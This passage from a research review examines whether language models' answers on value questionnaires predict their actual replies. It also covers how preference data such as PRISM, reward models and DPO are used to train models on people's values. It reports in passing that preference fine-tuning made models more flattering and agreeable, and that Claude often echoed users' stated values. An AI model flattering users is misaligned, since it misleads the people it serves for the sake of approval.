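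The tags are probably noisy, though. With 46 ratings per reply, a correlation of 0.30 or more would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. There are 5,200 possible pairs of a reply and a value, so about 110 of the 286 tags in the dataset could be accidental. Accidental tags would push the correlation with any questionnaire towards zero, even for a model whose replies fitted its ratings perfectly. The test on the fifth group shows that not all the tags are accidental, but the true gap may be smaller than the one between 0.74 and 0.31.

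The method's main limit is its use of fixed replies. A model may favour one of the five candidates but write something quite different when it composes its own reply. Song and colleagues had the models write ten replies of their own to each request, then ranked all fifteen by probability. The highest-ranked candidate typically came fourth, so the candidates were at least plausible. Song and colleagues describe their measure as between a questionnaire and free writing, and recommend it as a supplement to questionnaires.

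### Recognising what an item measures

A model that rates one benevolence portrait highly on a questionnaire usually rates the others highly too, and researchers have sometimes taken this consistency as a sign of stable values. In the longer PVQ, the value that an item measured explained 53 per cent of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance. In the replies, it explained about 4 per cent, which is no more than chance. It had a weak effect on people's average similarity ratings of the same replies, explaining 8 per cent of the variation, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance. A reply's probability also depends on its length and wording, which may hide some consistency in the models.

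Song and colleagues suspected that the consistency came from the wording of the questionnaires. A personality item about having "a forgiving nature" practically names agreeableness, while a Value Portrait item also tagged with agreeableness concerns whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. The researchers gave seven of the models each item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. The models' F1 scores, where 1 means no mistakes, averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on Value Portrait. Larger models did better on the questionnaires but not on Value Portrait.

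A model that recognises that a question is about benevolence can give the answer its training associates with a good assistant. The questionnaire profiles are consistent with this, since they favour benevolence and universalism over power. But recognising the value behind a question does not by itself make the answer misleading. Human respondents can presumably also tell that a portrait about being rich concerns wealth, and Schwartz wrote his portraits so that people could recognise their own values in them.

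Song and colleagues therefore tested the explanation by rewriting all 84 items of the longer PVQ and the longer personality questionnaire to hide what they measured. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49 to 24 per cent, with a drop in all eight models. On the PVQ, the share explained by the value fell only from 53 to 43 per cent, with a drop in five of the eight models, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.078). The PVQ rewrites also hid less, as the models' F1 score for recognising the values fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. The evidence that recognisable wording contributes to consistency is therefore strong for personality items and only suggestive for PVQ items. After the rewriting, agreement between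 questionnaires and replies rose for both values and traits.

### Personas that move the ratings but not the replies

Developers often tell a model to answer as an old person or a conservative. Song and colleagues gave seven models eight such personas and compared the resulting changes in the models' values with the differences between the corresponding groups in the European Social Survey. The table shows the cosine similarity between these changes and differences, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

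| Persona | 40-portrait PVQ | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Education below university | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaire, most personas changed the models' values in the same direction as in people, but the changes were over three times as large relative to the spread of each profile. The personas also changed the models' replies, but not in a human pattern. In the last column, the two personas in each of the gender, political and education pairs have opposite signs. Men and women differ from the average in opposite directions, so these signs would appear if both personas in a pair changed the replies in much the same way. A survey would have suggested that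 these models could represent old people or conservatives well, but the probabilities of their replies showed no evidence of this.

### Choosing between written actions

Other researchers have measured behaviour by having models choose between actions. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries with 11 topics such as health and religion to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models first stated whether they agreed with each value in each scenario and separately chose between the two actions. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, disagreed with social power as a value in the scenario about health in Nigeria, but chose the action that expressed it.

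Shen, Clark and Mitra used F1 scores to measure the agreement between models' statements and their choices. The averages ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for North America and Europe. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines.

These figures make the gap seem wider than it is. GPT-4o-mini's stated value conflicted with its choice in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15 per cent. Its F1 score of 0.56 is much lower than the 85 per cent rate of agreement because the researchers coded "disagree" as the answer to detect, so F1 leaves out the many cases in which the model endorsed a value and acted on it. A developer who wants to know how often stated values mislead would need the conflict rate as well as the F1 score.

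*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses VALACT-15K, a dataset built from 3,000 Reddit posts in which people ask for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 each wrote ten possible actions for every post, one for each of Schwartz's values, and the researchers divided the twenty actions into five questions with four options each. In one post, a mother objects that her former partner is taking their three-year-old son to a bouncy castle party at his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. She could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting, concentrate on her son's enjoyment or remind the father of the family traditions they had agreed on.

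Ten models and 47 Americans answered such questions and the 40-portrait PVQ. The value profiles from the two sets of answers correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values in each profile, the difference between these figures means little. The result confirms a gap in models but gives no reason to think it is wider than the gap in people. Other studies of values and behaviour also give reason to expect a gap in people.

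The ten models made almost identical choices. Their profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher with each other and at 0.99 with the average human profile. Individual people varied widely, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues conclude that alignment training has given the models uniform values, but some options may simply have been better advice. Proposing a meeting is a sensible response to a broken agreement whatever one's values, while bringing up family traditions seems forced. If so, the choices would be poor evidence of the values of whoever made them, and a weak correlation with the PVQ would be unsurprising.

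Both studies replaced a rating with another fixed choice, so neither shows what the models would have written to the mother.

### The same questionnaire with different results

Part of the gap may come from the survey scores themselves, because an unreliable measure cannot correlate strongly with anything. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters 143 WVS questions in several ways. The model either gave a number at once or wrote out its reasoning first. The program that produced the text either took the most probable next word every time (greedy decoding) or drew words at random according to their probabilities (sampling). Libovický then put average answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the mean squared difference between the model's answers and those of people. For one model, Mistral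 7B, the differences from American respondents were:

| | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

Among the populations that Libovický compared, the difference between two populations ranged from 0.009 (Americans and Britons) to 0.069 (Germans and Iranians). Mistral with reasoning and sampling was about as close to Americans as some Western populations are to one another, but with greedy decoding it was further from Americans than any two of these populations were from each other. A developer who used different decoding in the tests before and after training could easily mistake the resulting difference for an effect of the training.

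The choice of metric also matters. Across all settings, the mean squared difference and the KL divergence correlated at only 0.47. Neither measures whether answers correlate with one another as they do in people, for instance whether those who want a larger role for religion also tend to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický treated each repeated run of a model as one respondent, calculated the correlations between all pairs of questions, and measured how far these were from the human correlations. Human populations differed from one another by between 0.64 and 0.95. Mistral differed from the Americans by 1.62 in the setting where its average answers were closest to theirs. Its answers also correlated more strongly with one another than people's do.

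Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three ways of reading a model's answer to a WVS question. They used the probability of each option's label, the probability of the option's full text, and the option the model names in its written answer. The results of all three methods changed noticeably when the researchers changed the style of the prompt, reversed the labels or replaced letters with numbers, none of which changes the meaning of the question. They also had models rate actions in everyday situations, such as taking a spouse's elderly parents into one's home or finding them a care facility nearby. The models' survey answers correlated only weakly with these ratings under all three methods.

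Other results show more stable survey scores. When Huang and colleagues gave their ten models the PVQ in five different wordings, the scores varied by 9.3 per cent on average, which is modest, though more than the 2.5 per cent for choices in the Reddit dilemmas. The English and Chinese versions of the PVQ gave each model nearly the same profile, with correlations of at least 0.95. Larger models with carefully averaged prompts can therefore give fairly repeatable survey scores, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap between those scores and behaviour.

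### Free replies to dilemmas

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied what models write when they have no list of options. They used 36 templates to construct dilemmas between two opposing values. In one, an athlete close to a world record has to decide whether to stop for a collapsed rival. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, explained in their own words what the people involved should do. GPT-4o then rated, from 1 to 6, how much each reply resembled one from a person who held the values in question.

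To check GPT-4o as a judge, the paper compares the models' own PVQ ratings with GPT-4o's ratings of their answers to the same PVQ portraits. The correlation was 0.874, but it isn't evidence that survey answers predict behaviour, because the comparison involved no dilemmas. GPT-4o's ratings of replies also agreed with those of human judges (0.75) about as well as the humans agreed with one another (0.76).

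From the PVQ to the dilemmas, tradition rose by an average of 0.78 points relative to the other values, self-direction by 0.65 and benevolence by 0.64. Conformity fell by 0.99, universalism by 0.53 and power by 0.38. Tradition and benevolence rose in every model. Power fell in nine of the ten models, but in Song and colleagues' study it ranked higher in the replies than on the questionnaire in every model. The direction of the gap evidently depends on the models and on how researchers measure behaviour. The dilemmas may also have caused some of the changes, because they set each value only against its opposites (universalism, for example, only against power and achievement).

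Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also found that replies can be easy to steer. They told models to answer as someone with a stake in the dilemma, such as a strategist intent on national power or an environmentalist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the persona favoured it, lower with no persona and lowest when the persona opposed it. This is consistent with the failure of demographic personas in the study by Song and colleagues, because a strategist's position is plain from the description, while a model told only that it is a woman has to work out what, if anything, that implies for a particular request. A developer who knows which considerations should count could therefore write them into the prompt, but Ana's demographic details would be a poor substitute.

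### A stable core of survey answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, varied the context of survey questions on a far larger scale. They gave 106 models 242 WVS questions in 625 contexts, combining five levels of each of four pressures: economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. This makes about 16 million combinations of model, question and context, although the paper reports 31.8 million queries. The researchers converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

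Each model's answers shifted with the context but stayed around a centre, which differed between models. Answers about universalism and benevolence hardly moved, while those about power, stimulation and hedonism moved most. Most models' answers were further from those of every country's population than any two countries' answers were from each other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues interpret the stable centre as a model's values and describe it as resistant to correction. But when they tried to steer two small models, changing the prompt was enough for most values, which suggests less resistance.

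This is the best evidence that a model's survey answers are more than random noise, and a reason not to dismiss them altogether. But the main study collected only survey-scale answers, so its 625 contexts show how a model rates the importance of religion or work under pressure, not what it would advise a user under the same pressure.

### What instruction tuning changes

Song and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after instruction tuning. On average, the value that a PVQ item measured explained 42 per cent of the variation in the ratings before tuning and 61 per cent afterwards. With the rewritten items, the figure stayed at 45 per cent. Tuning seems to have made the ratings depend more on the measured value mainly when that value was easy to identify, although four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

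A developer who looked only at the questionnaire would have seen scores for socially approved values and traits rise in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the replies, the corresponding scores rose in seven and fell in five. The training had clearly affected the replies, since their value profiles changed in similar ways across the four pairs (average cosine similarity 0.78). But within each pair, the changes in the replies were almost unrelated to the changes on the PVQ (−0.10).

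However, survey training differs from instruction tuning and might keep a model's ratings closer to its replies, as it did for several values in the Reddit verdicts.

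## Conversations rated by the people who held them

A developer who doubts that survey ratings predict which chatbot replies people prefer can ask people to judge the replies directly. Ana would ask a chatbot for help with something in her own life, read several answers and mark the one she prefers, instead of filling in the PVQ.

### What one record contains

Suppose Ana's own sister wants the £4,000, and Ana asks for help in saying no. The record could look like this, with scores from 1 to 100:

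| Part of the record | Content | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Help with refusing her sister a loan of £4,000 | |
| Reply A | A short, kind refusal and an offer to go through the bills | 82 |
| Reply B | An argument for lending what she can afford to lose | 35 |
| Reply C | Five questions about the sister's debts | 60 |
| Reply D | A statement that an AI cannot advise on family matters | 20 |
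| Reason | "I'd already decided. I needed the words." | |
| Background | Age, country, religion, education | |

Ana's survey ratings were consistent with both A and B, but this record shows which one she wants. It also shows how she thinks an adviser should treat someone who has made up her mind, which the PVQ doesn't cover. Because the replies are complete texts, her scores reflect their tone and wording as well as their advice.

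The record is weaker evidence of Ana's values, because almost anyone who asks for help with a refusal will prefer a reply that gives it, however much they value benevolence.

Two public datasets of such records are PRISM, in which participants score every reply, and Community Alignment, in which annotators choose one favourite out of four. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that a single choice leaves the order of the rejected replies unknown. Ana's four scores give six ordered pairs of replies, while a single choice would give three, all with A as the winner.

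### How a model learns from a choice

Developers usually train on these records in pairs. One method starts with a reward model, a language model adapted to return a single number, r, for a reply to a given request. The difference between two such numbers gives the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the person's preference. Suppose the reward model first scores the kind refusal at 0.4 and the argument for lending at 1.0. It then gives Ana's preference for the refusal a probability of 0.35, so the penalty is 1.04. Once training has raised the refusal's score to 1.0 above the argument's, the probability is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly, including replies to requests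 that no participant made.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Nie and colleagues tried on pairs of statements, needs no reward model. It compares the probability p that the model in training gives each reply with the probability p₀ that the original model gave it:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), and β controls how closely the new model keeps to the original. Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves the probability of the argument for lending, the loss with β = 0.5 falls to 0.41. Unlike training on a rating of "5", training on this loss directly changes how likely the model is to give each piece of advice.

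However, the choices of people outside the training data are hard to predict. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model with seven billion parameters, trained on 21,474 PRISM pairs, identified the preferred reply in 64 per cent of pairs from 278 other people, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A model with half a billion parameters scored about three points lower. The difficulty is partly that people disagree, and a reward model with no information about the person has to score a reply the same for everybody. Using a larger model does not seem to be enough to solve this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify what a particular user wants, and a model with 20 billion parameters scored below a related model with seven billion on all three reported measures.

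### PRISM

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first completed a survey about themselves. They also described their values in a few sentences and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave.

Each participant then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening request, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two replies at each later turn. Participants then rated their reasons for choosing that model and wrote a comment on the conversation, averaging 29 words. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored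 replies.

Before their conversations, PRISM participants also rated how important it was for an AI to be factual, creative, safe, in line with their values and so on. Afterwards, they rated how well their chosen model had done on the same qualities and how much each had mattered to their choice. The later ratings correlated only weakly with the earlier ones. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation. Language models show a similar gap between their survey answers and their replies.

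Preferences also varied among raters. Participants in Asia ranked one Llama model seven places lower than the whole sample did, and those in Africa ranked a Mistral model seven places higher. In the American sample, even the most popular model, when shown with three others, would be a participant's favourite less than half the time.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters by repeatedly letting a small group pick one model for everyone. The American sample as a whole was slightly more satisfied on average when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative group of 100 Americans did, but non-white participants were less satisfied. As with survey data, average satisfaction can therefore rise while a minority's falls.

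PRISM's participants are far from representative of the world. Over 65 per cent are white, and over 40 per cent come from Britain or the United States (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, *PLURAL*, 2026). *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests one possible correction, which is to choose among PRISM's raters by a lottery that accounts for their demographics.

### The same people judge the trained models

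The obvious way to test a chatbot trained on Ana's judgements is to show her its replies. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, almost two years after the original ratings. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the ratings of all PRISM participants together. A second version also learned a short code for each person, which takes up the space of ten tokens in the prompt. Its loss was a weighted sum of the DPO loss with the person's own code and the DPO loss with a generic code.

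Participants talked to both versions, to the original Llama, and to a model whose prompt described them, without knowing which was which.

| Model | Share of first replies chosen as best (%) | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a personal code | 31.8 | +5.78 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5 | +4.33 |
| Original Llama | 22.0 | 0 |
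| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.61 |

People clearly preferred the fine-tuned models. The advantage was about as large in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a category absent from the original study, so the training transferred to a new kind of conversation. These ratings are more direct evidence than any survey experiment has provided, because the people who supplied the data judged whole conversations with the resulting model. The personal code added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like.

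People's preferences partly reflect the length of replies. The fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters and the original model's 306, and every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. When Kirk, Liu and colleagues adjusted for length, the advantage of the model trained on everyone's ratings shrank considerably, while the personalised model kept a significant lead. The PRISM researchers had tried to prevent length from affecting ratings by asking the 21 models to keep to 50 words, but longer replies still received somewhat higher scores.

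Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering and agreeable, by half a point on a ten-point scale, as scored by another model. They more often presented themselves as a friend with shared experiences (+0.63) and gave more specific answers (+0.46). With length held constant, specificity was most strongly associated with high ratings, but flattery and friendliness also raised them. A participant may rate a flattering reply highly and be worse off for it a year later, but the training data doesn't record that later effect. In a value survey, people at least report what they consider important rather than what they enjoyed reading.

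### Replies that differ in values

A person's choice between replies can reveal a value only if the replies differ on that value. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four replies are secular, a religious person can still choose the warmest or the best written, but that choice won't reveal whether they wanted a religious reply.

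In a survey, 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among replies to everyday requests. Most sets of replies varied along two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security ("survival") versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 language models answering in English almost always gave secular, self-expressive replies, which matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. When a model generated four replies independently, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average.

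Their remedy is to ask one model to write four replies together and to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional reply then rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a reply favouring survival values rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

They then tested whether more varied replies help training. GPT-4o stood in for raters who all held one value, such as traditionalism, and chose the reply closer to that value in each pair. Llama models fine-tuned on these choices between PRISM's original replies beat the same models without this fine-tuning only about half the time, close to chance. With the more varied replies, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, the experiment shows whether a set of replies can teach a value but does not measure what people think of the trained models.

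If PRISM's replies differed more in length and friendliness than in values, a model could learn mostly about preferences for length and friendliness from the participants' ratings. This may help explain the results of *PRISM-X*.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the new method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Two thirds of the choices come from non-English conversations. For 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see disagreement directly instead of inferring it from different conversations.

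The median annotator made 67 choices, each among four replies. Each choice carries at most two bits, so together they provide up to 134 bits about that person, compared with 103 for the 40-portrait PVQ. The advantage over the survey therefore comes less from the amount of information than from its being entirely about which reply someone wants.

Annotators also gave a reason for 44 per cent of the choices. One annotator liked a reply for its measured advice and its recognition that children develop at their own pace. Without the reason, a developer could not tell whether that person valued patience with children or preferred a calmer style. Agarwal and colleagues object that both PRISM and Community Alignment mostly record preferences between generic replies, without isolating the values behind them. The objection matters most when a developer wants to apply someone's values to new situations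 or explain whose values a model follows. A developer who only wants better replies to similar requests may not need to identify those values.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on Community Alignment and compared its answers on 900 open-ended dilemmas with national value profiles from a study of managers. The training brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's. Their own dataset, which language models wrote from people's survey answers, did better in both countries. Indian evaluators judged replies from the model trained on that dataset more typical of Indian values 62 per cent of the time, while Brazilians were almost evenly divided (52 per cent). The comparison favours data made to represent a country, whereas Community Alignment records disagreement among Indians, so there is no particular reason to expect training on it to move a model towards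 an Indian average.

Rated conversations are also expensive. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes each, or about £15,750 in total, excluding other costs. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour. By comparison, Li and colleagues spent about $6 per culture on fine-tuning with existing survey answers.

Simulated raters are not yet a good substitute for people, though they would be cheaper. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o received each participant's profile and the four conversations that person had held, and identified the person's favourite model 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The participants were not fully consistent either, as their own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time.

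### Inferring values from casual chats

If the conversations people already have with chatbots revealed their values, developers could do without both paid ratings and questionnaires. Yun and colleagues tested whether they do with their twenty participants, who were in their twenties and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks. The participants sent an average of 159 messages each to a chatbot called Day, which was instructed to be a curious friend, with no mention of values.

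The AI's prediction of a PVQ rating matched the person's own exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and was within one point 63.6 per cent, on average over the nineteen values. Random guesses on a six-point scale would give about 17 and 44 per cent. Always guessing the same number could do much better than random, because people's answers cluster. In the invented distribution used earlier to estimate the information in a PVQ answer, always guessing 5 would be exactly right 35 per cent of the time and within one point 80 per cent.

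The correlation of about 0.58 between the predicted and self-reported values is therefore better evidence that the chats helped, though part of that correlation may reflect priorities most people share, such as valuing benevolence over power.

The survey answers were also an imperfect standard. In a blind comparison, five of the twenty participants preferred the AI's chart of their values to the one based on their own answers. One said the AI did best on the items he had found most ambiguous, where his honest answer was "it depends". Another realised she had misread some questions about leadership. A Korean participant thought she had chosen middle answers out of habit and would be more opinionated if she took the survey again.

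The AI's typical mistake was to assume that participants didn't care about values they hadn't mentioned. One participant rated his country's security 5, but the AI gave it a 2 because he had never mentioned it. When he read the AI's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. Another participant cared a great deal about nature, but the AI gave that a 2 as well, although he had talked about meditation and expected the AI to see a connection. Questionnaires avoid this mistake by asking everyone about every value.

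In another test, an AI answered questions in the participants' place, including general ones about wealth and community and personal ones the participants had written themselves. Participants rated how much the answers resembled them from 1 to 6. On the personal questions, answers based on a month of chats averaged 4.83, and answers based only on the nineteen survey scores averaged 4.62, a small difference in a group of twenty. On wealth, the survey-based answers scored very slightly higher. These results support the argument for survey training that a model can fill in much of a person's outlook from a few ratings. However, the questions were about the participants' own views, not about advising someone else in a particular situation.

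Participants enjoyed some of what the AI had noticed, but 17 of the 20 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. One said that Day had seemed like a person while "taking notes" in the background. Someone chatting about her evening may not know that she is also describing her values, unlike a survey respondent, who knows which questions she has answered.

### Whose values appear in usage logs

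Companies that run chatbots have far more conversations than researchers could commission. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies relied substantially on interpretation rather than facts. To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations and extracted the values, and the researchers saw only aggregated results.

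The models found 3,307 different values, or considerations that appeared to influence what Claude wrote, in its replies. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9) and transparency (17.4). Others depended on the task, such as "healthy boundaries", which was especially common in advice about relationships. This variety supports the complaint by Cahyawijaya and colleagues that surveys measure too few values.

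The logs were less informative about users. The models found no values for the user in 54.9 per cent of conversations, and none for Claude in 1.4 per cent. Much of this difference comes from the method, which counted Claude's values even when they were only implied but counted users' values only when users stated them. Huang, Durmus and colleagues chose the stricter rule for users to respect their privacy. A looser rule would find more values, but it would also risk the kind of guesswork that led the AI in the study by Yun and colleagues to mistake people's silence about a value for indifference to it.

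Even when a user states a value, it may describe the task more than the person. Authenticity was the most common human value, and it appeared most often in work on marketing content, fiction and career materials. A user who asks for an authentic advertisement has said little about her guiding principles. Ana's request for help refusing her sister would probably count as stating no value, while a reply advising her to set healthy boundaries would add one to Claude's list.

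Claude also often repeated values that users had expressed. When it supported the user's values, it and the user expressed the same value 20.1 per cent of the time. The logs cannot show whether this was appropriate or flattering, because users saw only one reply and did not judge it.

A developer might try to infer that judgement from behaviour, such as how long people continue a conversation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had both stated preferences and behaviour for the same participants. The model a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. Developers who trained on unrated logs would therefore have little evidence of which replies users preferred, and would mostly teach a new model to repeat the values of the old one.

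## Written scenarios and simulated dialogues

Researchers can also supply context by writing down a situation and attaching a judgement to it, which avoids paying people to hold and rate conversations. Some have used short stories about manners or texts labelled by value, and others have used whole dialogues between invented people. Language models wrote much of this material, so it is unclear whose context it reflects.

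### Stories with a rule attached

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) includes a story in which Michael, at dinner in a friend's house, eats everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the paper, this would be a mistake in Egypt, where a guest should leave a little food to show that the host provided plenty. The story comes with a country, an abstract value (appreciation of the host's effort), a rule of thumb about leaving food, and a verdict on Michael's behaviour.

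Michael appreciates his host and acts on it, but judging his action also requires the rule that connects appreciation with leaving a little food on the plate. In Schwartz's terms, the rule supplies an action's relevance to a value in a particular setting, which a questionnaire rating leaves out.

Rao and colleagues took their norms from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with people from each community. For every country and type of etiquette, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three stories in which the character follows a norm, three in which the character breaks one, and three neutral stories based on a norm from a different part of the world. None of the stories mention the country they are about. After automatic checks and rewriting, 2,633 stories covering 75 countries remained, or about 35 per country.

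Workers from the United States, Mexico and India checked 300 of the stories, with three workers per story, and endorsed the links between norm, rule, story and verdict 84 per cent of the time. This shows that the stories mostly match the Atlas, but not that Egyptians agree with it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas gives only the dominant customs of each country.

NormAd was built to test models rather than to train them. When the prompt gave only the country, the best models of the time chose the right verdict out of three for 51 to 56 per cent of the stories. Adding the abstract value raised this to between 59 and 63 per cent, while GPT-4 reached 87.6 per cent when given the rule. Newer models may well score higher. The rule nearly gives the answer away, so its advantage is unsurprising. The small gain from adding the value to the country is more informative. Given the value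 and the country, people from India, China and South Korea got about 90 per cent right, presumably because they already knew the rule, though they were tested on only 36 stories.

Adilazuarda and colleagues later trained models on NormAd, which helped some of them more than the survey did. The stories have an advantage because each verdict applies to a described action. The amount of information in the verdicts can't explain the difference. A choice among three options carries at most 1.58 bits, so 35 stories give at most about 56 bits per country, roughly half the limit for one person's answers to the 40-portrait PVQ. Even with the action described, training on the verdict corrects only one word and doesn't show a model how to tell Michael that he has made a mistake.

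Written scenarios and simulated dialogues suit etiquette because many people in a country could state the rules. No such rule settles whether to lend a sister £4,000, so a story that presented one answer as correct would mostly reflect its writer's opinion.

### Sentences labelled with values

Researchers can also label a text with the values it expresses, instead of attaching a rule to a story. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did this early on in *VALUENET*. They searched a large collection of everyday social situations for words associated with each of Schwartz's ten values and kept 21,374 short descriptions, averaging twelve words or word pieces. Online workers read the definition of a value and answered "yes", "no" or "unrelated" when asked whether someone who holds it would approve of the situation.

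Qiu and colleagues turned these answers into +1, −1 and 0 and trained small language models to predict them. The most accurate model matched the workers' label for 67 per cent of new situations. Qiu and colleagues then used one of these models as the reward model for a chatbot, which improved the chatbot's performance on a set of conversations in which each speaker has an assigned personality.

Four workers judged every situation, and Qiu and colleagues kept only those on which at least three agreed. Before this filtering, the workers' agreement was moderate (0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The filter makes the labels cleaner, but it removes situations in which the same value seems to count both for and against an action, which could easily include refusing a relative money. A model trained on the remaining situations learns mainly from cases that most people find easy.

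### Training towards a point in value space

A chatbot's reply can also express several values at once. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2024) scores each reply on each of Schwartz's ten values, which gives the reply a position in a ten-dimensional space. The score is +1 if the reply supports the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. In one example, a user asks what hitmen cost. A reply that warns the user about the law gets +1 for security, conformity and benevolence. A reply that quotes prices gets −1 for security and conformity, and +1 for achievement because it completes the task.

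The dataset has about 20,000 replies from several models, mostly to questions designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 labelled each reply five times using different prompts, and the majority label was used. Where the five labels differed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology corrected the label. Yao and colleagues then trained a smaller model, the evaluator, to predict the ten numbers for any new reply.

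To train a chatbot, they choose a target point E and reward each reply according to how near it comes:

reward = −distance(position of the reply, E)

They use the Hamming distance, which counts the values on which two positions differ. Suppose that the target is Ana's profile, reduced to three values. The loan request then shows what the reward can and cannot distinguish:

| | Benevolence | Security | Power | Distance | Reward |
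|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: Ana's profile | +1 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Urging the user to lend | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Helping her refuse, read as honest help | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Helping her refuse, read as abandoning a relative | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the evaluator interprets both replies as kind, they receive the same reward and training favors neither. If it interprets the refusal as unkind, training makes the chatbot more likely to urge people to lend. Ana's profile is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how the evaluator understands benevolence.

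Yao and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B, a small chatbot from 2023, towards a target that assigned +1 to security, conformity, benevolence, universalism and achievement, and 0 to the other five values. In their automatic and human comparisons, it became less harmful than the same chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model on preferences between the same replies. The ordinary method needed about five times as much data to match this result. Labels for ten values evidently provided more usable information than labels of which reply was safer.

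Other targets included national ones calculated from the European Social Survey. The average distance from the target fell by 32 per cent for Britain (from 3.30 to 2.24), 26 per cent for France and 24 per cent for the Netherlands. It fell by 49 per cent for a target that stressed only security, but by just 5 per cent for one that stressed only benevolence.

These figures show that the method can move a chatbot's replies, as well as its ratings, towards a target taken from a survey. But the same evaluator supplied the reward and measured the distances, so a chatbot could move closer to the British target by learning what the evaluator counts as British. No British person judged whether the chatbot had become more British.

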